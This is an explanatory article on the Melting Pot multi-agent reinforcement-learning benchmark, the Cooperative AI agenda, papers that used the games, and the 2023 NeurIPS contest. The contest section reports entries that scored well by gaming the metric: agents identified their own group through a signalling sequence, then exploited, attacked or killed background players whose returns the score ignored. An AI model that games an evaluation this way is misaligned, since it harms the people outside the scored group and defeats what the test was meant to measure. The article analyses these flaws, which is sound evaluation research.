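# Melting Pot in Cooperative AI research and its use with language-model agents

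## What Melting Pot measures and why Cooperative AI wanted such a test

Melting Pot is a set of multi-player games for testing artificial agents, together with a procedure for scoring them. The games take place on small two-dimensional grids where players move around, collect things and get in one another's way. DeepMind researchers released the set in July 2021 for agents trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents share an environment and improve by trial and error, each guided by a reward. Such agents can become very good at playing with their training partners and still fail with others. Melting Pot therefore has them practise a game among themselves and then play it with agents they did not train with.

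Melting Pot measures social generalization, which is how well an agent performs with unfamiliar partners in a familiar physical setting. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) illustrated the idea with self-driving cars in *Melting Pot*, the announcement on DeepMind's website. A self-driving car can get into trouble because the weather changes, or because other drivers behave unlike any it has encountered. Researchers had paid far more attention to weather and lighting than to the other drivers.

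Melting Pot became a common testbed in Cooperative AI, but it does not necessarily measure cooperation. Its designers wanted to cover every kind of strategic situation, including zero-sum games, in which one side gains only what the other loses.

### What the Cooperative AI agenda asked for

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues proposed the field in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a research agenda published in December 2020. They defined Cooperative AI as AI research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They mostly set aside AI alignment, the problem of making a machine's goals match its owner's. Instead, they take everyone's preferences as given and ask how parties who want different things can still benefit one another.

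They sorted the necessary capabilities under four heads:

- *Understanding* is the ability to predict what one's actions will lead to and what others will do, often by working out what they believe and want. Two researchers who would both gain from a joint project can miss it simply because one of them does not know which problem the other prefers.
- *Communication* needs a shared vocabulary, and it gets harder as interests diverge, since each side then has reasons to mislead the other.
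- *Commitment* is the ability to make promises and threats that others can believe. In the Prisoner's Dilemma each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect. No amount of information helps them. A binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other does would.
- *Institutions* are the conventions, norms and formal rules that hold cooperation in place, from driving on one side of the road to a constitution.

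Problems of trust and commitment arise in mixed-motive games, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a mixed-motive game of a kind called a social dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect. Dafoe and colleagues thought that machine-learning researchers had focused too much on games of pure conflict, where players have no reason to cooperate. The field's best-known multi-agent results came from chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft, which are all games of this type. By their count, around 10 to 15 percent of the references to multi-agent work in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers were to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2 percent in economics. The count was rough because it used keywords such as "chess" to identify the type of game, but the gap is large.

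For evaluation, Cooperative AI researchers wanted environments in which cooperative capabilities are "crucial to success, non-trivial, learnable, and measurable", and algorithms that can apply a social norm in new circumstances and with new co-players. They also asked whether tests could be built for an agent's readiness to coerce others, since skills that help with cooperation, such as reading other people's intentions, also help with coercion.

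A commentary in *Nature* on May 4, 2021 announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity. The Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures, made an initial commitment of 15 million US dollars, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* page. The foundation's mission is to support research on the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI, roughly the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare. It now lists new benchmark environments and "metrics of cooperative success" among the work it intends to fund.

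Melting Pot came out two months after the foundation and seven months after the agenda, so Dafoe and colleagues could not have listed it. Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel of DeepMind co-wrote both the agenda and the Melting Pot paper, which cites the agenda where it discusses the welfare of players other than the ones under test. Melting Pot only partly covers the four capabilities. Many of its games reward an agent for understanding its partners or following a local convention, but the designers noted that communication and language made up the largest area of existing research they had left out.

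### How the test works

The conference paper behind the suite is Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. Its starting point is a comparison with image recognition, where researchers judge a model on pictures that it did not see in training. Multi-agent reinforcement learning had no accepted equivalent. One reason is cost, since inventing a fresh test for a game-playing agent usually means designing a new computer game. With several players, though, there is a cheaper way. Each player is part of the problem that the others have to solve, so a change of players makes a new test out of an old game. Leibo and colleagues put this as an "equation":

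**substrate + background population = scenario**

The substrate is the physical part of the game, made up of the map, objects, rules and rewards, without the players. The focal population is the agents under test, and the background population is pre-trained co-players they have never met. A scenario puts a fixed number of players from each population into one substrate.

Developers first train their agents, with unlimited access to the substrate. The agents are not told the rules and have to learn by acting what brings reward. In most of the games, an agent sees the 11 by 11 squares around itself as a small colour image. Developers may use any training method that doesn't involve the background population. They may even show an agent its co-players' observations and rewards during training, although the agent won't have these during testing.

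During the test, the agents' networks no longer change, but the agents can still react to what they see and remember earlier moves. The tester fills the focal seats by drawing at random from the focal population, and the remaining seats from the background population. Because the draw is random, a developer cannot permanently assign one agent to one job, so the players have to work out any division of labour the group needs during the game.

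In *resident mode* the focal agents are the majority, and the test is usually whether they still get along with a few strangers present. In *visitor mode* they are the minority and often have to adapt to local conventions. Some scenarios split the seats evenly. Leibo and colleagues motivate these modes with the example of a car manufacturer that cannot know in advance whether its self-driving cars will be a handful among human drivers or most of the traffic. *Universalization mode* has no strangers. The tester draws a single agent and fills every seat with copies of it to see what happens if everyone behaves that way. An agent that always leaves the chores to others can do well when other players do them, but will fail in this mode.

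The strangers were also trained with reinforcement learning. The designers chose a behaviour and trained bots on a reward meant to produce it. Where a single reward was not enough, they combined several learned behaviours in sequence with a short script. They ran each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes and discarded those that did not behave as intended.

### Clean Up and Commons Harvest

Two of the games come up again and again in later research, and both are older than Melting Pot.

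Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) used Clean Up in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. In the Melting Pot version, seven players collect apples, worth one point each, in an orchard beside a river. Pollution builds up in the river at a constant rate. The dirtier the water, the slower the apples grow, and past a certain level they stop growing. Players can clean the river only at close range, so they have to leave the orchard and stop collecting apples to do it. This is a public goods dilemma because everyone benefits from a clean river, but only the players who clean it miss out on apples while they work. Players can also fire a beam that removes another player from the game for 50 steps of a 1,000-step episode.

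Commons Harvest has the opposite structure: nobody has to contribute anything, and the difficulty is to hold back. It goes back to laboratory experiments with people, which Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017) adapted for learning agents in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. In the open-field version sixteen players eat apples that grow in patches. An eaten apple can grow back, with a chance at each step that depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it:

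| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| three or more | 0.025 | 40 steps |
| two | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| one | 0.001 | 1,000 steps, a whole episode |
| none | 0 | never |

A patch therefore never regrows once players have eaten all its apples. A player alone in the field has no reason to take the last apple in a patch until the episode is nearly over, but in a group, another player may eat any apple that one leaves.

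What a focal agent should do depends on who else is there. The Clean Up scenarios show this because they keep the river and apples the same and change the other players. In one scenario, three focal agents join four altruists who clean all the time and hardly eat, and the designers think the focal agents should eat and let the altruists work. In another, four focal agents play with three free riders who never clean, so the focal agents must keep the river clean themselves or starve. In other scenarios, the strangers take turns, switching between cleaning and eating every 250 steps, or clean only if they see one or two others cleaning.

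### The score

Melting Pot's main score is the focal per-capita return, the average total reward of the focal agents. Suppose a game has $N$ seats, of which $m$ go to focal agents. Let $c_i$ be 1 if seat $i$ is focal and 0 if it is not, and let $R_i$ be the total reward that the player in seat $i$ collects in an episode. Then

$$\bar{R}_{\text{focal}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

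where the expectation runs over the random draws of focal and background players and over chance events in the game. The rewards of the background players drop out, because $c_i$ is zero for them. Their behaviour still matters a great deal, since it decides what the focal agents can earn.

Raw returns are hard to compare across games: a good result is in the hundreds in one and below ten in another. Leibo and colleagues therefore rescaled them, scenario by scenario, so that the worst agent tested gets 0 and the best gets 1:

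$$\text{score} = \frac{\bar{R}_{\text{focal}} - R_{\text{worst}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{worst}}}$$

The researchers included an agent that moves at random as a low reference point and an "exploiter", trained directly on the test scenario for its own reward, as a high one. The random agent usually scored worst and the exploiter best. But in Commons Harvest and some of the Clean Up scenarios, the exploiters did badly because they were selfish in games that call for cooperation.

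In an invented example, two focal agents join five background players in Clean Up and earn 90 and 110, so the focal per-capita return is 100. The worst agent ever tested on this scenario earned 20 and the best earned 120, so the score is (100 − 20) / (120 − 20) = 0.8. This score doesn't include the background players' returns. If they averaged 60 each, the seven players together would have 500 points. If the focal agents had still earned 90 and 110 but behaved in a way that reduced the background average to 30, the total would be 350 and the score would still be 0.8. The score also depends on the other agents tested. If a later agent earned 220 on the same scenario, the score for the original return of 100 would drop to 0.4.

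The designers knew that the score leaves out the other players. They wanted one clear number that would work for every game in the suite. The total reward of all players would not, because it is always zero in a zero-sum game, as Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) point out in *Melting Pot 2.0*, the expanded second edition. For agents that might be deployed, Leibo and colleagues proposed two secondary measures. One is the average return of the background players, as a hint of what the agents might do to people around them. The other is how evenly the background players share their income, which is 1 if all earn the same and 0 if one of them gets everything. They cite Dafoe and colleagues when proposing these measures.

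### What the first agents did

The 2021 release had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. Leibo and colleagues tested three learning methods on it: A3C, a standard method from 2016; V-MPO, a newer method with strong results in single-player games; and OPRE, which was designed for several players. They trained one agent per player position in every game, each for a billion steps. The networks were tiny by present standards, with a memory of 128 units, and the results are now mostly of historical interest. V-MPO had the best average score, largely because it did well in the competitive games. In the two cooking games, no method did better than random play.

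One comparison has aged better. For each method the researchers also trained a "prosocial" variant, whose agents shared all reward equally during training, so that each of them in effect worked for the group average. One might expect such agents to shine in a suite full of social dilemmas. Leibo and colleagues found that overall they did worse with strangers than the selfish ones. In Clean Up, on the other hand, they were the only agents to learn anything significantly better than random play. The raw returns per focal player in the two running examples show both effects:

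| Agents | Clean Up, own group | Clean Up, copies of one agent | Clean Up, with 3 free riders | Commons Harvest, own group | Commons Harvest, with 2 over-harvesters | Commons Harvest, with 6 over-harvesters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, selfish | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| A3C, shared reward | 36.9 | 20.9 | 3.5 | 51.2 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| OPRE, selfish | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.2 | 16.1 | 16.7 |
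| OPRE, shared reward | 72.8 | 16.7 | 18.7 | 64.0 | 23.7 | 10.4 |
| V-MPO, selfish | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 16.3 | 16.2 | 15.9 |
| V-MPO, shared reward | 188.6 | 13.5 | 28.4 | 65.7 | 24.5 | 13.4 |

The zero scores in Clean Up follow from its rules. A selfish learner gets no reward for leaving the orchard to clean the river, and the players who stay behind get most of the apples that grow as a result. Each agent therefore learns by trial and error to stay, the river fills with pollution, and apples stop growing. When agents share reward, the cleaner also benefits from every apple that anyone picks, so it has a reason to learn to clean. Selfish learning also lowered scores in Commons Harvest, where selfish agents playing together earned about 16 points each, while agents moving at random earned 30.

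The shared-reward agents lost much of this advantage when they played with strangers. They had only met partners who were also working for the group, and Leibo and colleagues attribute part of their poor performance to this, because they had learned to cooperate but not how to respond to someone who doesn't. In Commons Harvest, two over-harvesting strangers among sixteen players wiped out most of the advantage of restraint. With six, the restrained agents did worse than the selfish agents, presumably because the strangers took the apples they had left.

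The game of Stag Hunt illustrates the mechanism. Two players who both choose "stag" get 4 each. A player who chooses "hare" gets 2 whatever the other does, and one who chooses "stag" against "hare" gets nothing. Among seven hare players, selfish A3C agents scored 28.6 and shared-reward agents scored 6.6. Exploitation cannot fully explain this gap, because the shared-reward agents also did worse among seven stag players, 20.9 against 34.2, where there was hardly anyone to exploit them. The paper mentions another handicap that would explain this result: shared reward makes it hard for a learner to tell whether its own action or another agent's earned the points, and an agent that receives them either way may learn to do very little.

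In Clean Up, the shared-reward V-MPO agents scored 188.6 points in their own group but only 13.5 when copies of a single agent filled every seat. Some of the agents had evidently learned to clean and others to eat, and seven copies of either kind score poorly. In Commons Harvest, all the agents can practise restraint at once, and the same method scored as well with copies (65.9) as in its own group.

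The ranking changes again when agents are judged by their effect on the background players. Leibo and colleagues calculated the secondary measures for the scenarios in which focal agents were not the majority, leaving out the purely competitive games. On average, the background players earned more alongside shared-reward agents than alongside selfish ones. The exceptions were the cooking games and the chemistry games (in which players carry molecules about to set off reactions), where the shared-reward agents had not learned the task well enough to help anyone. The gains usually did not make the background players' rewards less equal. Rewards did become slightly less equal in Chicken, a game in which players gain by being aggressive towards a partner who gives way, because the background players earned far more as a group but not every one of them could find a shared-reward agent to exploit.

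## How research papers have used Melting Pot, and the limits of its scope

Some papers run Melting Pot's held-out scenarios. Others use only the substrates, and train and test their agents in the same group. Only the scenarios test social generalization. A high score on a substrate without them shows that agents can learn to play it with one another.

### Melting Pot 2.0

In 2022 Agapiou and colleagues expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and more than 250 scenarios, and added asymmetric roles. The first edition fully supported only games in which all players had the same kind of view and the same actions. In the second, a player's view and actions can depend on its role. Developers can train agents for every role, but they don't know which mix of roles the test will use.

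Allelopathic Harvest is one of the games with roles. Sixteen players eat berries of three colours. By default, eight players prefer red and eight prefer green. A berry of the preferred colour is worth 2 points and any other is worth 1. At each step an unripe berry ripens with probability

$$p = 5 \times 10^{-6}\, b$$

where $b$ is the number of berries of that colour on the map. The 348 plants start out evenly divided, 116 to a colour, so $p$ is about 0.0006. If the players replant the whole field in one colour, it triples. Everyone gains from agreeing on a colour, but they disagree about which one, and each would rather eat than plant. In one scenario, four focal players who prefer red join twelve strangers who plant green. The designers' view is that the four must give in, because they are outnumbered.

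Agapiou and colleagues tested the same three learning methods as in 2021 and got a different ranking. A3C, which they renamed ACB, moved from last place to first, ahead of V-MPO and OPRE. Their main explanation is PopArt, a component that rescales rewards so that the same training settings work in games with very different scores. V-MPO already had it in 2021, but A3C did not. If they are right, the 2021 ranking was weak evidence of which method dealt best with other players.

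Some individual results are odd. In one cooking-game scenario, the random agent beat all the trained ones because it stayed out of the way of competent background cooks. In Coins, where players can pick up coins at their partner's expense, no method learned to cooperate, but the rescaled scores looked good because the random agent had done so badly.

### Papers that ran the scenarios

In *RPM*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) tried to prepare agents for unfamiliar players without including any in training. Agents that train together improve at the same pace, so each sees only a narrow range of behaviour. To widen that range, ranked policy memory (RPM) saves copies of the agents' policies (the rules by which they choose actions) throughout training and groups them into ranks by the return they earned. When a new episode starts, there is a 50 percent chance that the program replaces all the players'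 policies with saved ones. It draws a rank at random for each player and then a policy from that rank. Less skilled early versions therefore play alongside more skilled later ones, and the agents learn from those games too.

Qiu and colleagues added RPM to MAPPO, a widely used multi-agent method, then trained agents on six substrates and tested them on one scenario from each. RPM improved on plain MAPPO by about 400 percent on average. In Pure Coordination, where two players score only if they have collected the same colour, RPM agents earned 0.76, compared with 0.22 when saved policies were drawn at random regardless of rank. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the ranks made little difference (10.56 with them, 9.78 without).

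This is good evidence that practising with varied partners helps agents deal with strangers. It is weaker evidence about cooperation, because of what the six tests reward. The paper's appendix describes the strangers and the best response to them:

| Game | Strangers in the test | Best play for the focal agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | seven who give way | be aggressive |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | seven who cooperate | defect |
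| Clean Up | four who always clean | eat and never clean |
| Stag Hunt | seven who play "stag" | play "stag" |
| Pure Coordination | one who favours a colour | collect what the others collect |
| Rationalizable Coordination | one who favours a colour, with colours of unequal value | agree on the most valuable colour |

In three of the six games, an agent that exploits cooperators scores highest. In Chicken, for example, two players who both give way get 3 each, but a player who is aggressive when the other gives way gets 5 and the other gets 2. Qiu and colleagues write that agents that perform well in these games demonstrate the properties listed for each game. For Clean Up, these properties include reciprocity and fair resource sharing, but the best agent in their Clean Up test leaves all the cleaning to others.

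Testing one scenario per game also makes it hard to tell whether an agent is adapting to its partners or following a fixed strategy. An agent that always defects would do well in this Prisoner's Dilemma test without adapting at all. To rule that out, the researchers would have had to test the same agent with other kinds of unfamiliar partners.

*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used the same six games for a method that models the other players explicitly. Its agent, MRDG, trains with a varied pool of partners and stores what they saw and did. During play, it looks up the stored situations most like its own and takes the most common action as its guess about what each other player will do. A second network, called a hypernetwork, uses these guesses to set some of the weights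 of the agent's decision network, so the agent's policy changes depending on the other players.

Wang and colleagues compared MRDG with RPM and with CSP and ODITS, two methods for working with unknown teammates. These are the average rewards over four training runs, with standard deviations:

| Game | MRDG | RPM | CSP | ODITS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 34 ± 7 | 27 ± 5 | 26 ± 3 | 20 ± 8 |
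| Clean Up | 233 ± 29 | 152 ± 43 | 87 ± 55 | 18 ± 31 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 12.3 ± 0.56 | 9.8 ± 1.37 | 6.1 ± 0.78 | 5.6 ± 2.07 |
| Stag Hunt | 14.6 ± 1.3 | 13.7 ± 2.2 | 2.6 ± 4.3 | 2.4 ± 0.5 |
| Pure Coordination | 0.75 ± 0.06 | 0.66 ± 0.13 | 0.18 ± 0.15 | 0.18 ± 0.05 |
| Rationalizable Coordination | 2.06 ± 0.25 | 1.65 ± 0.38 | 0.27 ± 0.08 | 0.17 ± 0.05 |

MRDG had the best average everywhere, although its lead over RPM in Stag Hunt was well within the spread of scores. The hypernetwork seems to be the most important component, because removing it lowered scores the most in both games, from 14.6 to 7.0 in Stag Hunt and from 12.3 to 6.7 in Prisoner's Dilemma.

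The test conditions for these agents are less clear. Wang and colleagues write in the main text that they trained on all six substrates and tested on one scenario from each, but the appendix describes training on five substrates and testing on the sixth, which would change the rules as well as the players. They also write that the test partners may include policies held back from their own pool. Those policies would come from the same training process as the agent's practice partners, so they would probably be more familiar to it than DeepMind's bots.

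Another problem is that Wang and colleagues assume the agent maximizes the whole team's reward, which removes the dilemma. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, for a total of 6, while a defector gets 5 against a cooperator, who gets 0. An agent paired with a cooperator should therefore cooperate to maximize the team's reward but defect to maximize its own. Readers can't tell from MRDG's score of 12.3 whether it cooperated with cooperators or defected against them.

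### Papers that borrowed the games

Toledo and Prorok (2024) left the test scenarios out of *CoDreamer* because they wanted to study cooperative performance, not social generalization. A CoDreamer agent learns a simulation of the game, called a world model, and practises inside it, so it needs less real play. Nearby agents also exchange learned numerical messages when predicting what will happen and when choosing what to do.

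Toledo and Prorok tried this on four Melting Pot games: Daycare, Coop Mining and two cooking games. After only 500,000 training steps, CoDreamer beat the same agent without messages. Both did far better than IPPO, a standard method without a world model, which never scored above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They also replaced the players' individual rewards with the sum of what everyone earned. In Coop Mining, a player can dig up iron alone for one point or join others to mine gold, which earns each miner more. A player rewarded individually might prefer the safe iron, but with a shared reward it doesn't matter who earns a point, so the players only have to coordinate. The result is good evidence that messages help a team with a common goal. It doesn't apply to strangers, who couldn't read the messages, or to players with conflicting interests.

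Other papers use the games for purposes that don't require unfamiliar co-players. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) uses only Clean Up, to study how fairly a group shares its income at different levels of altruism. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) uses three substrates to check whether a method for giving game characters distinct personas works outside the paper's own grid world. Its held-out test set consists of personas, not co-players.

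*Role Play* (2024) tests how an agent adapts to different partners, but the partners are not Melting Pot's, so its results are not comparable with scores on the official scenarios. It uses two-player versions of Harvest and Clean Up, with partners trained for the study to be selfish, prosocial or averse to inequality. In Clean Up, the agent cleaned all the time when its partner was selfish. With a prosocial partner, it cleaned while the partner harvested and harvested once the partner left the orchard.

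### Whether Melting Pot is a standard benchmark

Leibo and colleagues write on the project's page that they "hope" Melting Pot will become a standard benchmark for multi-agent reinforcement learning. The available counts of benchmark use suggest that it had not by the end of 2022. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, reviewed 75 papers published between 2016 and 2022. The leading benchmark was the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), in which a team of agents fights small battles from a video game, and its only rival was the Multi-Agent Particle Environment (MPE), a set of simple two-dimensional tasks. Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023), in *How much can change in a year?*, added 29 papers from April to December 2022. SMAC still led by a large margin, followed by MPE, and newer environments had generally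 not caught on.

Both counts cover only cooperative work, in which all agents share one reward, so they would miss most research on mixed-motive games. They also end about when Melting Pot 2.0 appeared. There seems to be no similar count for mixed-motive papers or for later years. *SMAClite* (2023) states that the field had no consensus on a standard benchmark, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making* (2025) still describes SMAC and MPE as widely used.

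The best-known alternatives to Melting Pot mostly test cooperation among agents whose interests are fully shared. Teammates win or lose together in SMAC, in Overcooked, where cooks share a kitchen, and in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews all three. Wang and colleagues used SMAC and Overcooked to test purely common interests and Melting Pot to test mixed motives.

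People clearly use the software, but download figures also don't show whether they ran the scenarios or only the games. Around September 2025, ecosyste.ms' *dm-meltingpot* page recorded 729 stars on GitHub, 139 copies by other developers and 1,283 downloads in a month. Automated programs had submitted 46 of the 48 code changes proposed in the preceding year, so most of the proposed changes were routine upkeep.

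Two of the games can more plausibly be called standard. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes Commons Harvest and Clean Up as standard benchmarks for social dilemmas and cites five papers that use them. Three of those papers came out before Melting Pot, so at least part of the games' standing comes from earlier work. Melting Pot itself contributed the set of strangers, which much of the research that uses its games leaves out.

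### Cost

One likely reason for leaving them out is that Melting Pot is slow. Its games run on ordinary processors, and agents need many steps to learn them. *Generalising Multi-Agent Cooperation through Task-Agnostic Communication* (2024) reports that 6.4 million steps took 18 to 24 hours, while 12 million steps in VMAS, a simulator for simple physical tasks, took 6 to 12 hours. The comparison is rough because the set-ups differed. At the paper's Melting Pot pace, the billion steps DeepMind gave its own agents would take four to five months.

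In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) addressed this by rebuilding nine games, mostly from Melting Pot 2.0, to run on graphics processors. On the same machine, a billion steps of Coins took up to 3 hours in SocialJax and about 150 or 1,300 hours in Melting Pot, depending on the training software. They report overall speed-ups of 50 to 400 times for Coins and 50 to 140 times for Clean Up. The gain comes entirely from running many copies at once. A single copy of Clean Up runs at 1,100 steps per second in SocialJax, slower than the original's 2,700, but 4,096 copies together run at about 610,000.

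Guo and colleagues also criticize OpenSpiel and PettingZoo, two general collections of games, for lacking a standard protocol for evaluating agents in social dilemmas. They credit Melting Pot with being the first standardized benchmark of this kind. Its lead designer, Joel Leibo, is one of their co-authors. Their other objection to Melting Pot is that DeepMind never released the code for its baseline agents, which makes the published results hard to reproduce.

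The speed makes larger comparisons practical. In one, Guo and colleagues varied how much weight agents gave to each other's rewards. In Clean Up, selfish agents earned nothing as a group, and agents that shared all rewards equally earned 970. Agents that valued a co-player's point half as much as their own earned 1,780, although results varied a lot between runs. Guo and colleagues think keeping some self-interest helps an agent learn which of its actions led to rewards. If so, pooling all rewards, as Toledo and Prorok did, can earn even the group less than giving others' rewards partial weight.

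SocialJax doesn't replace the Melting Pot test, however. The maps differ, agents see a grid of numbers instead of an image, and the main experiments score agents alongside those they trained with. Guo and colleagues did put separately trained cooperators and defectors into the same games, but to check that the games are social dilemmas. In the open version of Commons Harvest, a single defector badly reduced everyone else's returns.

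### Fixed rules and missing language

Wang and colleagues criticize research on unknown teammates in general for keeping the game fixed between training and test, because a deployed agent may face a new task and new partners at once. Agapiou and colleagues kept the game fixed in Melting Pot to isolate the social part of the problem. If both the rules and the players changed, a low score could mean that the agent misjudged its partners or that it didn't understand the game.

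This is a good reason for the design, but it means a high score doesn't show whether agents can apply a social norm in new circumstances, as Dafoe and colleagues wanted. An agent that leaves the last apple in a patch may have learned restraint in general, or only how to treat apples in that game. Researchers can't tell which from Melting Pot scores unless they withhold whole games from training, as the appendix to the MRDG paper describes.

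The lack of language is harder to defend, and the designers acknowledged it in 2021. Players can still signal a little through their actions. In Allelopathic Harvest, a player's figure takes on the colour of the berries it last planted, so others can see which side it is on. Researchers can also add a message channel, as Toledo and Prorok did. Melting Pot suits research on communication fairly well because each player sees only part of the map and can use information from others.

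But such a channel works only between agents that learned its code together. When those agents also share a reward, as in CoDreamer, they have no reason to deceive each other. Melting Pot scores don't measure whether an agent could negotiate a cleaning schedule with an agent it hasn't trained with, or whether it would then follow the schedule.

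## The 2023 contest and whether a high score shows cooperation

In autumn 2023 the Cooperative AI Foundation, MIT and Google DeepMind ran a contest that ranked agents by their Melting Pot scores, as part of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The organizers presented it as a contest in cooperative intelligence. Teams competing for a prize have more reason than researchers ordinarily do to look for ways of scoring well without cooperating.

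### From a definition to a score

Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, the organizers' report, define cooperative intelligence much as the foundation does: how well an agent can pursue its own goals while also raising social welfare, in many environments and with many kinds of other agents. They adapted this from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. For simplicity, they take social welfare to be the total return of all $N$ players, focal and background alike:

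$$w = \sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i$$

To turn the definition into a number, they averaged Melting Pot's usual score, the focal per-capita return, over a chosen set of scenarios. If $F$ is a team's entry, $S$ a scenario and $P$ the organizers' choice of scenarios, then

$$\mathrm{CI}(F) = \int \bar{R}_{\text{focal}}(F \mid S)\, dP(S)$$

This formula does not include social welfare, which affects the score only through the choice of scenarios. The organizers chose only scenarios where an agent can achieve its goals while promoting social welfare. This makes cooperation one way to score well, but a high score shows cooperation only if there is no other way. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Melting Pot Contest 2023* page made the stronger claim to entrants that agents must cooperate to attain a high per-capita return.

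The stronger claim was not true of every scenario. In one public Clean Up scenario the focal agents visit a group of altruists, and in one Prisoner's Dilemma scenario they visit players who always cooperate. In both, as in the tests Qiu and colleagues used, exploiting the other players earns the most reward. Other scenarios include players who punish exploitation. Some of the Prisoner's Dilemma bots, for example, cooperate until someone has defected against them once or twice, and then defect for the rest of the game.

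### The contest

The organizers chose four substrates and published 22 scenarios for them:

| Game | Players | Public scenarios | One of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 7 | 9 | free riders join a focal majority |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena | 8 | 6 | focal agents visit bots that stop cooperating after two defections |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | 3 | focal agents visit a group that plants green berries |
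| Territory: Rooms | 9 | 4 | an aggressor joins a focal majority |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma game, players collect tokens that stand for cooperating or defecting and then play the dilemma with another player they meet. In Territory: Rooms, they claim stretches of wall with a beam. They can also break through walls and permanently remove other players by shooting them.

More than 600 people took part, and 73 teams submitted agents for the public scenarios. The organizers had prepared 51 held-out scenarios with background players that the entrants could not inspect. For ten days, teams could test their agents on 12 of these and adjust them based on the scores, so almost a quarter of the final test was not entirely new to them. Each of the 23 finalist teams then picked up to three submissions, which the organizers ran for 80 episodes on all 51 scenarios.

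The organisers rescaled the scores so that 1 was the best result of the baseline agents from *Melting Pot 2.0*. Eight teams scored above 1. Some had improved on standard learning methods, for instance by adding rewards for useful behaviour, so the contest produced better learning agents, but the best score did not come from a learning agent.

### How the winners scored

A team called Marlshmallows won with agents that followed hand-written rules, with a separate set for each game. The team watched how the agents did in different scenarios and adjusted the rules, which was practical because the games are fairly simple. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes the rules in detail.

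In Clean Up, the focal agents walk to the west wall and line up. At step 35 the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others in the line only eat. This divides the labour within the group even though the tester draws its members at random. But one cleaner stops when it sees two other players in the water, and the other stops when it sees three. If strangers are willing to clean, the focal agents can leave much of the work to them.

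The rules for Territory: Rooms are more hostile. Each focal agent begins by turning and firing its claiming beam in a fixed sequence. Any neighbour that does not do the same must be a background player. The focal agents claim any wall that is free or belongs to a background player, and from step 70 they break through walls to reach more. When they can reach a background player, they try to shoot it, staying out of its range and using the delay after each of its shots. The contest banned messages between agents but let them signal through visible actions, so the opening sequence was allowed.

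Other teams had similar ideas. One, called rookie, combined neural networks with strategies fixed in advance. It wanted its agents to cooperate with one another in the Prisoner's Dilemma but to cooperate less with background players, or even defect against them. In Allelopathic Harvest, it tried to mark its agents by turning them blue, an unpopular colour. The plan failed because the team had swapped red and blue in its image processing and noticed only on the last day.

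Teams wanted to tell focal players from background players because the score leaves out the background players, so a team lost no points by harming them. Trivedi and colleagues looked at the top 12 teams and found that those with high focal returns often left the background players with low returns, especially if the agents followed hand-written rules. In one recorded case, two focal agents killed the only background player and then shared the territory. They cooperated well with each other and scored higher for it, but the organizers' definition of social welfare also included the player they killed.

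Recognizing one's own group does not have to harm outsiders. In another recorded case, the background players in Clean Up would start cleaning if a focal agent did. The focal agents lined up to identify one another, got the background players to clean, and then switched to eating. The organizers do not consider this necessarily antisocial, since everyone benefits from a clean river, even though the background players did most of the cleaning.

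The top two teams also owed their rank to a few games and did badly in the others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the winning agents preferred red tokens to green ones regardless of how the other players had behaved. The organizers estimated the abilities of eight entries, and the winner had the lowest estimated ability in this game. An entry with a poor overall score had the highest estimated ability in Allelopathic Harvest.

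### What the organizers would change

The organizers had assumed that learning agents would not exploit the difference between focal and background players, and had not considered that people might write rules to do so. They concluded that they should have ranked teams on each game separately, so that no team could win by excelling at a few, and that they should have judged entries by several measures of social welfare. They also suspected that the final scenarios had been too similar to the public ones.

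Only the change to the measures would directly address the harm to background players. Separate rankings and more varied scenarios would require teams to build agents that do well in all the games, but these agents could still do well at the expense of others. Leibo and colleagues had proposed in 2021 using the average return of the background players to measure such harm, but the organizers did not rank teams by it.

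### Which abilities the scores reflect

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the final results to find out whether the highest-scoring entries were also the most cooperative. All five authors had co-written the contest report. The organizers had labelled each of the 51 scenarios by whether it made each of 16 demands. The reanalysis kept seven of these: reciprocity, convention following, forgiveness, teaching, coping with time pressure, dealing with prosocial newcomers, and being a visitor.

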